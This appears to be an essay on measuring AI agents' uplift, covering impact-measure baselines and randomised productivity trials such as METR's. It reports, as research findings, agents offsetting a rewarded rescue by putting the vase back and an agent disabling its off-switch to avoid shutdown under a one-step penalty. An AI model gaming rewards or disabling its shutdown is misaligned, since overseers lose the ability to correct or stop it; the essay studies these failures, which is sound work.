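If the baseline is the starting state, an agent is penalized for every change, even one it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Agents with a relative-reachability penalty took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change. On the service desk, this baseline would blame the agent for disks that filled up by themselves. A simple before-and-after comparison of logs has the same flaw.

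The inaction baseline excludes natural change, because the sushi would also disappear if the agent had never acted. It fails in a different test, in which the agent is rewarded for lifting a vase off the belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the intact vase counts as a deviation and is penalized at every step. Some agents learned to lift the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting. Offsetting also depends on the measure of deviation. A penalty that covers only irreversible losses does not apply to lifting the vase, so the agent has nothing to undo.

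Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise baseline in *Conservative Agency* to prevent offsetting. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. However, an agent that drops a vase from a tall building may not be penalized for the breakage, because once the vase is falling, it would break even if the agent then did nothing.

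The remedy is to simulate both futures, one starting from the state after the drop and the other from the state if the agent had held on. The agent does nothing further in either simulation, and the analyst compares what happens later. The vase breaks only in the first. Turner and colleagues illustrate the size of the error with an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. A one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, because the shutdown is still a step away. Comparing with the shutdown itself gives a penalty of 250 if each later step counts 0.996 times as much as the one before, as it did in their experiments. There, an agent that compared single steps disabled the switch, while one that simulated both futures left it alone.

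Even this can leave an agent with no reason to clean up. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, because the vase would break if the agent did nothing from then on. The penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door afterwards. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives a similar example with a car. Once the car has accelerated, doing nothing would take it through a red light and into a pedestrian, and braking doesn't cancel the penalty for that. Both works favour the never-acted baseline for this reason. They combine it with a task reward that continues for as long as the task stays done, so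 that the agent doesn't put the rescued vase back.

### When the baseline varies by chance

The never-acted state is hard to determine in an environment where small differences grow. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) describes a test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent builds some patterns and removes others, and on some boards a "spawner" creates new living cells at random. Two runs without any agent can therefore end in different states. An analyst who compared the agent's final board with a single never-acted board would count those chance differences as side effects.

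SafeLife instead compares distributions of states. It lets the board run on after the agent has finished and records 1,000 successive states, then does the same for a copy on which the agent never acted. It calculates how often each cell type appears at each position in the two sets, then measures how much cell density would have to move, and how far, to turn one set of averages into the other. Even two runs of a random board in which the agent never acts differ by about 10% of the average number of random cells. This gap shrinks with the square root of the number of states, so recording four times as many would halve it.

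A service desk has the same problem if disks fail 30 times in one month and 45 times in another with no agent involved. SafeLife takes all its samples from one long run, which requires a system that keeps returning to its typical states. A service desk can't rely on this, because a deleted mailbox, for example, may never be restored. It needs samples from many separate runs or offices.

Comparing distributions can also hide whether the agent or someone else caused a particular outcome. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. An agent that always stops the person, but itself breaks the vase in a different 10% of runs, leaves the distribution of broken vases unchanged, so its average effect on vases is zero. Finding out whether it broke a particular vase requires a counterfactual rerun, which Krakovna and colleagues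 doubt is practical outside a simulator.

### Using these distinctions to measure uplift

The three baselines come from work on penalties that shape an agent's behaviour in training. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, continues this work by adjusting the weight of a penalty to limit how often bad outcomes occur in the long run. Measuring uplift uses the same distinctions for a different purpose, and not all of the problems carry over.

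Offsetting mostly disappears, because uplift has a sign. A penalty typically treats a rescued vase as a deviation from the baseline, whereas an uplift measure counts it as a gain, which the agent would lose by putting the vase back. The sign also makes it possible to add up the effects of single actions. Let V_k be the average outcome if the agent takes its first k actions and the alternative then takes over. The effect of action k is V_k − V_{k−1}, and over T actions the intermediate terms cancel:

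(V_1 − V_0) + (V_2 − V_1) + … + (V_T − V_{T−1}) = V_T − V_0

The stepwise effects therefore sum to the effect of the whole deployment, if the analyst follows every future to the same end date. Opening the door leads to the loss of one vase and closing it saves one, so the total is zero. On the service desk, with no action as the alternative, the network setting scores −10 and the nine repairs score 1 each, so the total is −1. An analyst who branches only at each ticket leaves out the network setting's −10.

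Regular reporting can also leave it out. Suppose the agent changes the setting on 30 June and the laptops go offline when they restart in July. The second-quarter report ends before any fault appears. If the third-quarter report branches on 1 July, the faulty setting is present in both worlds, and the agent's 9 repairs count as a gain. Together the reports show a gain of 9, but the agent's true effect is a loss of 1. Naiff and Goel describe a similar compromise for training penalties, in which the never-acted baseline restarts at the beginning of each fixed window, and note that it misses effects that arrive after the window ends. The company can avoid the error by branching every report at deployment, or by tracking the effects of June's actions through July.

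The assumption that the alternative to the agent is doing nothing carries over least well. Krakovna and colleagues observed in 2018 that on a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash. Under that baseline, an agent that spills coffee in the car would receive no penalty, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Starting the baseline earlier may not help. Lindner and colleagues consider an agent that takes over a moving car from a human, where doing nothing is dangerous from the outset. Measuring uplift against a car with no driver would make almost any agent look good.

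Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better default, but say a default that works for every task is hard to define. An evaluator of a single deployment only has to name the real alternative to the agent. For the service desk, that alternative is technicians, who work from the first day in the never-acted baseline and take over today in the stepwise baseline.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines its baseline as the expected value of what follows if nobody deploys the agent, starting from the state of the world when the agent becomes available. Performance below that value is detrimental. The baseline includes improvements that people may go on making to the world without the agent. The definition doesn't specify which alternative "no agent" stands for.

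### How long to follow the outcomes

The end point can change the answer as much as the branch point can. Suppose the agent's quick fixes save the desk 20 hours a month for three months and then start to fail, so that the desk loses a net 15 hours a month. The cumulative uplift is 60 hours after three months, 15 after six and −30 after nine. A short study can also understate what the agent adds. If rewriting a script takes 30 hours and saves 10 a month, the work shows no net gain until after the third month.

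Studies of software give some idea of the effects that appear later. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) covers 37,623 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Five commercial agents opened 33,596 of them, and humans opened the rest in the same projects over the same period. The researchers followed each accepted change for 90 days to see whether anyone rewrote or reversed it. On several measures, the agents differed more from one another than from humans, so one agent's results are a poor guide to another's.

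*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) also followed code after it was accepted and found no overall difference in maintenance between agents' and humans' code. But agents' code received corrective maintenance at a 46% higher rate and bug fixes at a 45% higher rate, on average, and the burden varied widely between projects. A company that counted only total maintenance would miss the extra repairs. Neither comparison is randomised, so some of the differences may come from the kinds of work people give to agents.

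Some side effects appear only when somebody tries to do the next job. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) treat side effects as harmful because people may want other tasks done later in the same environment. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) puts this idea into practice by having AI models make a second change on top of either an agent's code or a human's. Across four benchmarks and four models, building on the agent's code more often lowered the success rate, though the effect varied with the model and the type of task. The study covered only two successive changes and didn't test humans building on agents' code. A service desk could run a similar test by giving technicians the same new jobs on systems maintained by the agent and on systems maintained by other technicians.

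Each piece of work also needs the same length of follow-up. If bad repairs fail after exactly 60 days, a 90-day study will include failures only from repairs made in the first 30 days. If repairs are spread evenly, the study will miss two-thirds of the failures. If the technicians' repairs date mostly from the start of the study and the agent's from the end, the agent will look more reliable than it is. The analyst can stop counting new repairs on day 30, or use survival analysis, which accounts for how long each repair was observed.

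The study should run long enough to catch the slowest important failure. If an agent renews a security certificate for one year without arranging the next renewal, a 90-day study will end before the certificate expires and miss the fault. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) notes that earlier studies of AI-written code mostly looked at its quality when new or at short-term effects, and cites one in which development sped up before accumulated problems slowed it down.

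Longer studies accumulate more noise from unrelated events. If each month's estimate has a standard error of 10 hours and the months are independent, the total has a standard error of about 17 hours after three months and 35 after a year. A one-off saving of 60 hours would be clear at three months and much less certain at twelve. Evaluators can publish the cumulative uplift at several dates chosen in advance.

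Some consequences will still be outstanding whatever the end date. The agent may leave temporary workarounds, disabled alerts or half-finished migrations that stay in place even if the company switches it off. Inspecting these on the last day gives an estimate of how long they would take to fix. If technicians would need 12 hours to clean up after the agent and 5 to clean up after their colleagues, the analyst should subtract 7 hours from the agent's uplift.

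## Randomised uplift studies

A randomised trial assigns each piece of work by chance to the agent or to a control condition and runs both over the same months, so the control condition provides the baseline. The branch point is the moment of assignment.

Random assignment can still give one side harder tickets by chance, but the analyst can calculate how large that error is likely to be. Suppose the desk randomly sends 100 tickets to the agent, which resolves 75, and 100 to technicians, who resolve 60. The standard error of the difference is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 100) = 0.065, so the 95% interval around the uplift of 15 percentage points runs from about 2 to 28 points. This interval accounts for chance differences between the two groups of tickets. Most problems in trials of AI arise because people ignore their assignment, abandon the work afterwards, or decide beforehand which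 work to enter, and the interval doesn't account for those decisions.

### What to randomise

The company can randomise cases, tasks or people. Cases arrive from outside, like tickets or job applicants. Randomising them gives the trial a large sample and lets every technician work in both conditions, so differences between technicians mostly cancel out. Tasks are pieces of work that participants choose and describe before randomisation. Randomising tasks suits software developers, who largely pick their own work, but it lets participants choose what goes into the trial.

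Randomising people makes sense when the agent changes how somebody organises the whole day, or when a technician who learns a trick from the agent would use it on the next control ticket. The cost is precision, because tickets handled by the same person tend to turn out alike. The number of tickets the trial needs grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of tickets per person and ρ is the correlation between the results of one person's tickets. With 50 tickets each and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so 1,000 tickets from 20 technicians are worth about 290 independent ones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit according to how the treatment could spread from one participant to another.

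### Offering the agent and using it

Random assignment determines who may use the agent, but people still decide whether to use it. Suppose the company offers the agent on 500 randomly chosen tickets. Technicians use it on 60% of them, and 69% of the 500 are resolved, compared with 60% of the control tickets. The effect of the offer, or intention-to-treat effect, is 9 percentage points. Managers can expect a gain of about that size if they make the agent available to staff who behave in the same way.

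To find the effect of using the agent, an analyst might compare the 300 tickets on which technicians used it with all the others. But technicians chose those 300, perhaps because they looked routine, so the comparison loses the benefit of randomisation. A better method keeps the two assigned groups whole and scales up the difference between them:

effect of use = (result if offered − result if not offered) / (use if offered − use if not offered)

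Here that is 9 / 0.6 = 15 points. If technicians had also used the agent on 10% of the control tickets, it would be 9 / 0.5 = 18 points. This estimate applies only to tickets on which the offer changed whether the technician used the agent. It also assumes that the offer has no other effect, which would be wrong if technicians took less care because they knew the agent was available as a backup. Managers deciding whether to buy the agent need the 9-point estimate. The 15-point estimate is closer to what they need if they are considering making the agent compulsory, but it doesn't cover tickets on which technicians would not have used it even when offered it.

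Excluding participants after randomisation can also change a result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomised 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models. Participants attempted five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. On one task, counting everyone who entered the trial, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet-only group succeeded (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025).

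The second result is statistically significant at the usual threshold, but attendance came after assignment, so AI access could have affected who kept coming. In this trial, 64 people in each group met the attendance rule, which gives little sign of such an effect. The two sets of 64 could still differ in the kinds of people they include, so Hong and colleagues are right to use the full sample for their main results.

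Excluding the agent's failures is harder to defend. *Can AI interview?* (2026) randomly assigned 45 people to a chat interview with either an AI or a human. On the first day, the AI repeated questions, and in one interview it wrote at length about something else. The researchers discarded the AI's four interviews from that day, kept the four human ones, and repaired the system. Their conclusions held when they left out the whole first day, but that check also excludes the failures. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well the repaired system interviews. But a company that had deployed the first version would have had four bad interviews, and an estimate of the agent's uplift there should include them.

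### Contamination and blinding

Contamination occurs when people in the control group get the treatment. If the agent adds 15 points wherever technicians use it, and they use it on every treatment-group ticket and 20% of control-group tickets, the measured uplift is 12 points. Paskov and colleagues list easy access to the treatment as a particular difficulty in trials of language models, since a control participant may need only a phone to use one.

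Hong and colleagues blocked AI models on the study's laptops and network, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasionally using AI tools to help with the study. Excluding those four didn't change any conclusion, though others may have used AI without reporting it.

Assigning each staff member to only one group can also help. *Better Together* (2025), a recruitment trial, had 1,108 job applicants complete an interview with an AI and randomised whether the recruiter saw the report. Each recruiter reviewed applicants from only one group, so none could apply what they had learned from the reports to applicants without one. However, a strict recruiter then affects only one side of the comparison, so such a trial needs several recruiters in each group.

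Unlike a drug trial, an uplift study has no placebo, so participants know whether they have the agent. Those with it may work harder to make it succeed, and those without it may lose interest or try to prove they don't need it. Researchers can still hide the group assignments from whoever judges the results. Hong and colleagues' assessors didn't know which participants had used AI, and the hiring managers in *Better Together* saw each applicant's résumé without the AI report or the group assignment. Hong and colleagues also gave everyone four hours of AI training before randomly assigning them to groups, so the training couldn't explain a difference between the groups.

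### How large a trial has to be

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size. For a success rate of p₁ in one group and p₂ in the other, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent cases for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 60% to 75% takes about 150 tickets per group. Detecting a rise from 72% to 75%, the agent's lead over technicians with their existing tools in the earlier example, takes about 3,400. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which increases both figures by about 70%.

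Many trials are small. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with the people running them and found a median sample of 110. If each person contributed one result and the control group succeeded 60% of the time, the AI would have to raise the success rate by about 23 percentage points for a trial of that size to have 80% power.

Very hard tasks reduce statistical power further. Hong and colleagues' main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access could have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to detect a doubling from 6.6%.

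Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. The AI group also did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but these results aren't independent, because the same people took the steps one after another. The evidence suggests a modest benefit from the models of mid-2025, but it is also consistent with no benefit.

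A much smaller pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025), assigned five novices to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five to use the internet alone. Three of the five people with AI completed the task on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five with AI had succeeded. The paper reports three of five for the control group, but the attempts it describes add up to two successes. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which could have narrowed the gap.

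Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies should aim to describe where AI helps rather than seek statistical significance. Watching ten people closely is a good way to learn where AI helps, but it can't show how large the uplift is. They also recommend tasks that hardly anyone can complete without AI, to leave room for improvement. Hong and colleagues' main result illustrates the risk of choosing such hard tasks. If nearly everyone in both groups fails, the trial has few successes to compare.

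### METR's trial of early 2025

The best-known trial of AI and software development is METR's, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for new contributions.

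Each developer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on each job. If so, the developer could use any AI tool or none, and most used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. If not, they could use no generative AI. The developers earned $150 an hour, recorded their screens, and reported their time on each job, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

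They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, 136 of them with AI allowed and 110 without. The quantity of interest was

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

In the raw data, tasks took 34% longer with AI. Judging by the developers' forecasts, however, random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. After adjusting for the forecasts, Becker and colleagues estimate that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

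Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, so a trial that counted lines would have suggested a large gain. Becker and colleagues instead defined each task before randomisation and measured the time to finish it.

The 19% slowdown is the effect of permission to use AI. In the recordings that the researchers labelled, developers didn't use AI in 16.4% of the cases where it was allowed. If permission had no effect in those cases, the slowdown from actual use was about 19 / 0.836 = 23%. The researchers also found three instances of banned AI use in 54 recordings, too few to change the estimate much.

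Developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: developers expected too much of AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the code. Several of these would matter less for a newcomer on a small project, and the tools are now much better.

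### What people believed

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. For a job that takes an hour without AI, those figures imply about 46 and 48 minutes with it, but the trial's estimate is 71 minutes. Outside experts were no more accurate. On average, 34 economists forecast a 39% reduction and 54 machine-learning specialists forecast a 38% reduction.

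The developers could judge time reasonably well, as their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and had to imagine the other version. The trial's estimate also comes from times the developers reported, so their task-by-task records contradicted their overall impression. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Davison that the team's work does not fully explain the gap.

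Developers' mistaken beliefs about AI's effect on their speed may have contributed to the slowdown. Those allowed to use AI could still work without it, so if they had known when it would slow them down and cared only about speed, having the option shouldn't have made them slower. But some said that working with AI took less effort, and a person might reasonably choose an easier way of working even if it is slower.

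People don't always overestimate AI's help to the same degree. Between the second and eighth weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast in October 2026. METR, which spent several weeks examining the company's data, considered the polls very weak evidence. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI use accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration.

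The gap between 12 and 2 isn't all misjudgement, since one person can finish tasks much faster without speeding up the whole company by the same amount. METR's figure doesn't come from a randomised trial either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind the figure.

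### METR's trial of late 2025

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had switched to agents that could carry out whole tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. METR kept the earlier procedure but paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150. The trial collected over 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial.

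| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so these figures are only weak evidence that AI had begun to save time. The change from +19% to −18% also doesn't measure how much the tools improved, because six of the original developers did not take part in the second trial and the tasks were different.

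METR (2026) calls the data an unreliable guide to how much AI helped developers, mainly because of which developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The lower pay probably made these problems worse.

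An invented example shows how withholding tasks affects the result. Suppose developers have 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI:

| | Tasks | Hours each with AI | Total hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 60 | 0.9 | 54 |
| Withheld | 40 | 0.3 | 12 |
| All | 100 | 0.66 | 66 |

The researchers randomise the 60 submitted tasks and correctly find that AI saves 10% of the time on them. Across all 100 tasks, AI saves 34 hours, or 34%. Adding more developers who withhold tasks in the same way would make the 10% estimate more precise but no closer to 34%.

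Knowing that developers withheld 40 tasks isn't enough to correct the estimate, because the overall saving would be 6% if AI saved no time on those tasks and 46% if it did them instantly. METR thinks its results probably understate the true speed-up, because developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. That is plausible, but it relies on the developers' expectations, which were badly wrong in the first trial. METR's reasoning can hold even if developers misjudge the size of the saving, but only if AI helps more on the tasks where they expect it to.

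There is a little evidence that AI speeds developers up more on tasks where they expect it to save more time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the published data and found a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after finding that higher thresholds produced larger differences, and didn't estimate the uncertainty, so the pattern is only suggestive.

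TFD also roughly adjusted for selection by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them about as much as it did in the most favourable cases in the data. This raised the estimate to 20%. The calculation deliberately favours a large speed-up, and TFD doesn't offer it as a best guess.

Unfinished work caused another problem, because some developers were less likely to complete tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of them. Suppose each group has ten one-hour tasks and ten three-hour tasks, and AI saves no time at all. If developers abandon the long tasks in the control group, the average time for its completed tasks falls from two hours to one. The AI group's average stays at two hours, so AI appears to double the time. This error would also hide a real speed-up.

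Agents also made time harder to measure. A developer might spend ten minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and do something else during the 50 minutes it runs. Counting the whole hour would include time spent on other work, but counting only the ten minutes would leave out any attention the developer gave the agent while it ran. Some developers also said that the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, or that agents had changed the kinds of tasks they attempted. METR considers these problems less serious than the missing developers and tasks.

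### Assisting a person and taking over the work

In most of these trials, AI helps a person who remains in charge. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) reports one such trial, on work close to that of a service desk. The trial randomly assigned 162 identity administrators, who manage the rules for who can access a company's systems, to work with or without a Microsoft agent that advises on those rules. Those with the agent were 48% more accurate and 43% faster.

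Both groups could use web searches and other AI tools, so the baseline is an administrator with existing tools, which suits a buyer deciding whether to add this agent. Total time was about 35% lower with the agent, falling from 61.9 to 40.4. The 43% reduction also counts the extra time the control group would have needed to match the agent group's accuracy, which Bono and colleagues had to estimate. On two of the four tasks, they compared the times of only those people who answered correctly. Fewer people did so without the agent, so that comparison may set the control group's strongest members against a broader range of people in the agent group.

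The groups also differed in experience. In the control group, 20 of the 83 people had one to three years, compared with 8 of the 79 with the agent. Adjusting for this made a significant difference on only one accuracy measure. The participants were freelancers working in a simulated company, and the researchers work for the company that makes the agent. The trial gives good evidence that the agent helps with these exercises, but a live system would add complications such as office rules and the consequences of mistakes.

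*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that takes over the work itself. In August 2024, Alibaba randomised 647 customer-service workers on its shopping site Taobao. They handled 680,676 chats during the study. For 302 workers, an agent answered a set of standard enquiries while the worker supervised and stepped in when necessary. The other 345 handled every chat themselves.

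The agent shortened the chats it was eligible to handle and had little effect on how often customers came back with the same problem, but customers rated those chats substantially lower. A company that measured only speed and repeat contacts would have missed the lower ratings. Customers rated only 17% of chats, though the share was similar in both groups. Across all chats, including those that workers still handled, service became faster with no material change in quality.

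These results describe an agent with a human ready to step in. Quality held up when workers took over because the agent had reached the limits of its ability, but less so when the customer was already upset. That comparison isn't randomised, so upset customers might have given low ratings whoever served them. The agent was eligible for fewer than 10% of chats. After 17 days, Alibaba gave it to all workers, which ended the control group before any slower effects could show.

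*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of hiring systems, describes a randomised study by Jabarian and Henkel in which an AI voice agent interviewed job applicants, while human recruiters still evaluated them and decided whom to hire. The study measured the agent's effects on job offers, job starts, retention and productivity, so it could detect a poor interview that led to a poor hire.

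Counting lasting hires per applicant, rather than per person hired, keeps the comparison between human and AI interviews fair. Randomisation makes the two groups of applicants comparable, but not the two groups of people hired, because the interviews helped to determine who was hired. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 applicants. Human interviews lead to 100 hires, of whom 80 stay for a month, and AI interviews lead to 120 hires, of whom 90 stay. Retention among those hired is lower in the AI group (75% against 80%), but that group produces 10 more lasting hires.

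### How to repair the coding trials

METR proposes six ways to continue measuring AI's effect on developers. Each deals with some of the problems of its late-2025 trial and creates or worsens others:

| Proposal | What it repairs | What it worsens |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | Refusals and unfinished control tasks | Cost, and evidence about slower effects |
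| Records of how developers use AI | The absence of people who refuse to work without it | The baseline, which is no longer randomised |
| Better questionnaires and studies of time use | The absence of withheld tasks | Dependence on what people believe |
| Fixed tasks | Developers' choice of which tasks to submit | Resemblance to their real work |
| Tests of agents working alone | The need for people to work without AI | Evidence about what an agent adds to a person's work |
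| Randomising developers instead of tasks | Withholding of individual tasks | Refusals and statistical power |

METR acknowledges that randomising developers has drawbacks. Developers who won't do half their work without AI are even less likely to join a trial that could bar them from using it at all. Randomising developers also greatly reduces statistical power. If developers' average task times have a standard deviation of 40% of the mean, a trial that splits 57 developers into two groups would have a 95% interval extending about 21 percentage points either side of the estimated effect, however many tasks each developer completed. Measuring everyone's speed before the trial would narrow the interval but take more of their time.

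Fixed tasks are the most direct answer to withholding, because the researchers decide what everyone works on. But they also remove a valuable feature of the first trial, the experts' familiarity with the code. This was one likely reason for the slowdown, so a trial on unfamiliar code could find a speed-up that wouldn't occur in the developers' own projects.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, which METR published in November 2026, describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

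The pilot compares two models, so nobody has to work without AI, which avoids the refusals that damaged the previous trial. It also counts only active human time, which makes it easier to time people while an agent runs. But it measures uplift over an earlier system, not over an unaided person. People with Fable 5 would be 1.8 times as fast as people without AI if Opus 4.6 gave no advantage on this task, and 3.6 times as fast if Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed. The result also comes from a single task, making a program run faster, which unusually has a clear numerical score.

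An evaluator could measure the uplift on several types of fixed task and weight each type by how often it appears in records of developers' real work. In the invented example above, the trial would include both types, and weighting their savings of 10% and 70% by 60 and 40 gives the correct 34%. The records would have to show what developers did before they had AI, because the agent may change how often they do each type.

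The service desk starts from an easier position than METR did, because employees file the tickets and technicians can't withhold them. The company can randomly assign each ticket to a group as it arrives and count it in that group however it is handled. If a technician leaves a control ticket open for three days because the agent would have made it easy, the ticket still counts in the control group's average as unresolved after two working days. The company should still check whether technicians are neglecting control tickets, because neglect would mean the control group no longer shows how the desk would perform without the agent.

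## When treated and untreated work share an environment

Random assignment makes the agent's tickets and the technicians' tickets comparable at the start, but it doesn't stop one group from affecting the other afterwards. This interference can pass through anything the groups share:

- **Queues.** If the agent clears half the queue quickly, technicians have more time for the control tickets.
- **Reviewers.** If people have to approve the agent's work, the control group's work waits longer for approval.
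- **Code and systems.** A fault that the agent introduces slows everyone down, and a login script that it repairs helps everyone.
- **Customers.** A customer who had a bad chat with the agent may be harder to please when they next reach a person.
- **Prices.** If an agent raises one seller's prices, buyers may move to sellers in the control group.
- **Training data.** An older system in the control group may learn from the agent's successful repairs.

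The agent's uplift looks too small if anything helps the control group, and too large if anything harms it. Paskov and colleagues call these effects spillovers, as distinct from contamination, and note that they are especially likely in classrooms, laboratories and workplaces, where people share what they have learned.

### Twenty developers and 100 reviews

Suppose twenty developers each write 5 changes a week and reviewers can handle 100 a week, so the team reviews and merges all of them. A trial then gives agents to ten randomly chosen developers, who start writing 10 changes a week each. The team now writes 150 changes a week but can still review only 100. If the two groups share the reviews in proportion to what they submit, the developers with agents merge 100 × 100 / 150 ≈ 67 changes and the others merge 100 × 50 / 150 ≈ 33.

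The agents appear to have doubled productivity because the group using them merged 17 more changes a week than before the trial, while the other group merged 17 fewer. Each group of ten had merged 50, so the total stayed at 100. If all twenty developers get agents, they will write 200 changes a week and still merge 100.

Managers who are deciding whether to give everyone the agent need the full-deployment effect, which *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* and other work on online experiments call the global treatment effect. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) defines it as the difference in performance between using the new system for all users and using the old one for all users. For N units, it is:

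full-deployment effect = (1/N) × Σ [Y_i(everyone has the agent) − Y_i(nobody has it)]

A trial that treats half the units observes neither of these outcomes. Both of its groups work in a half-treated environment, as the middle rows of this table show:

| Developers with agents | Merged by each developer with an agent | Merged by each developer without | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5.0 | 100 |
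| 1 | 9.5 | 4.8 | 100 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 100 |
| 19 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 100 |
| 20 | 5.0 | – | 100 |

A comparison within any middle row gives a ratio of 2. The full-deployment effect, which compares the first row with the last, is zero.

The size of the error depends on how many changes reviewers can handle. At 120, the trial would still show a doubling (80 against 40), but full deployment would raise the total by 20%. At 200, both would show a doubling.

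A trial can also mislead when only the treated group uses the limited resource. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues, 2024) studies programmes such as Keheala, which helps tuberculosis patients in Kenya keep taking their medication. Patients confirm each day that they have taken it, and a human supporter contacts those who don't. In the paper's model, enrolling more patients without hiring more supporters eventually makes patients wait longer for help, so the average effect shrinks. Beyond a certain point, enlarging the trial makes it less likely to detect the effect.

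The service-desk agent could have the same problem if it passes one ticket in ten to senior technicians who can take 20 a day. A pilot with 200 tickets a day would produce 20 handovers, which the seniors could handle, but full deployment on 400 tickets would produce 40. Boutilier and colleagues recommend that trials report how quickly people received the service, since a trial's result applies only to the level of staffing it had.

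### A company that doubled its pull requests

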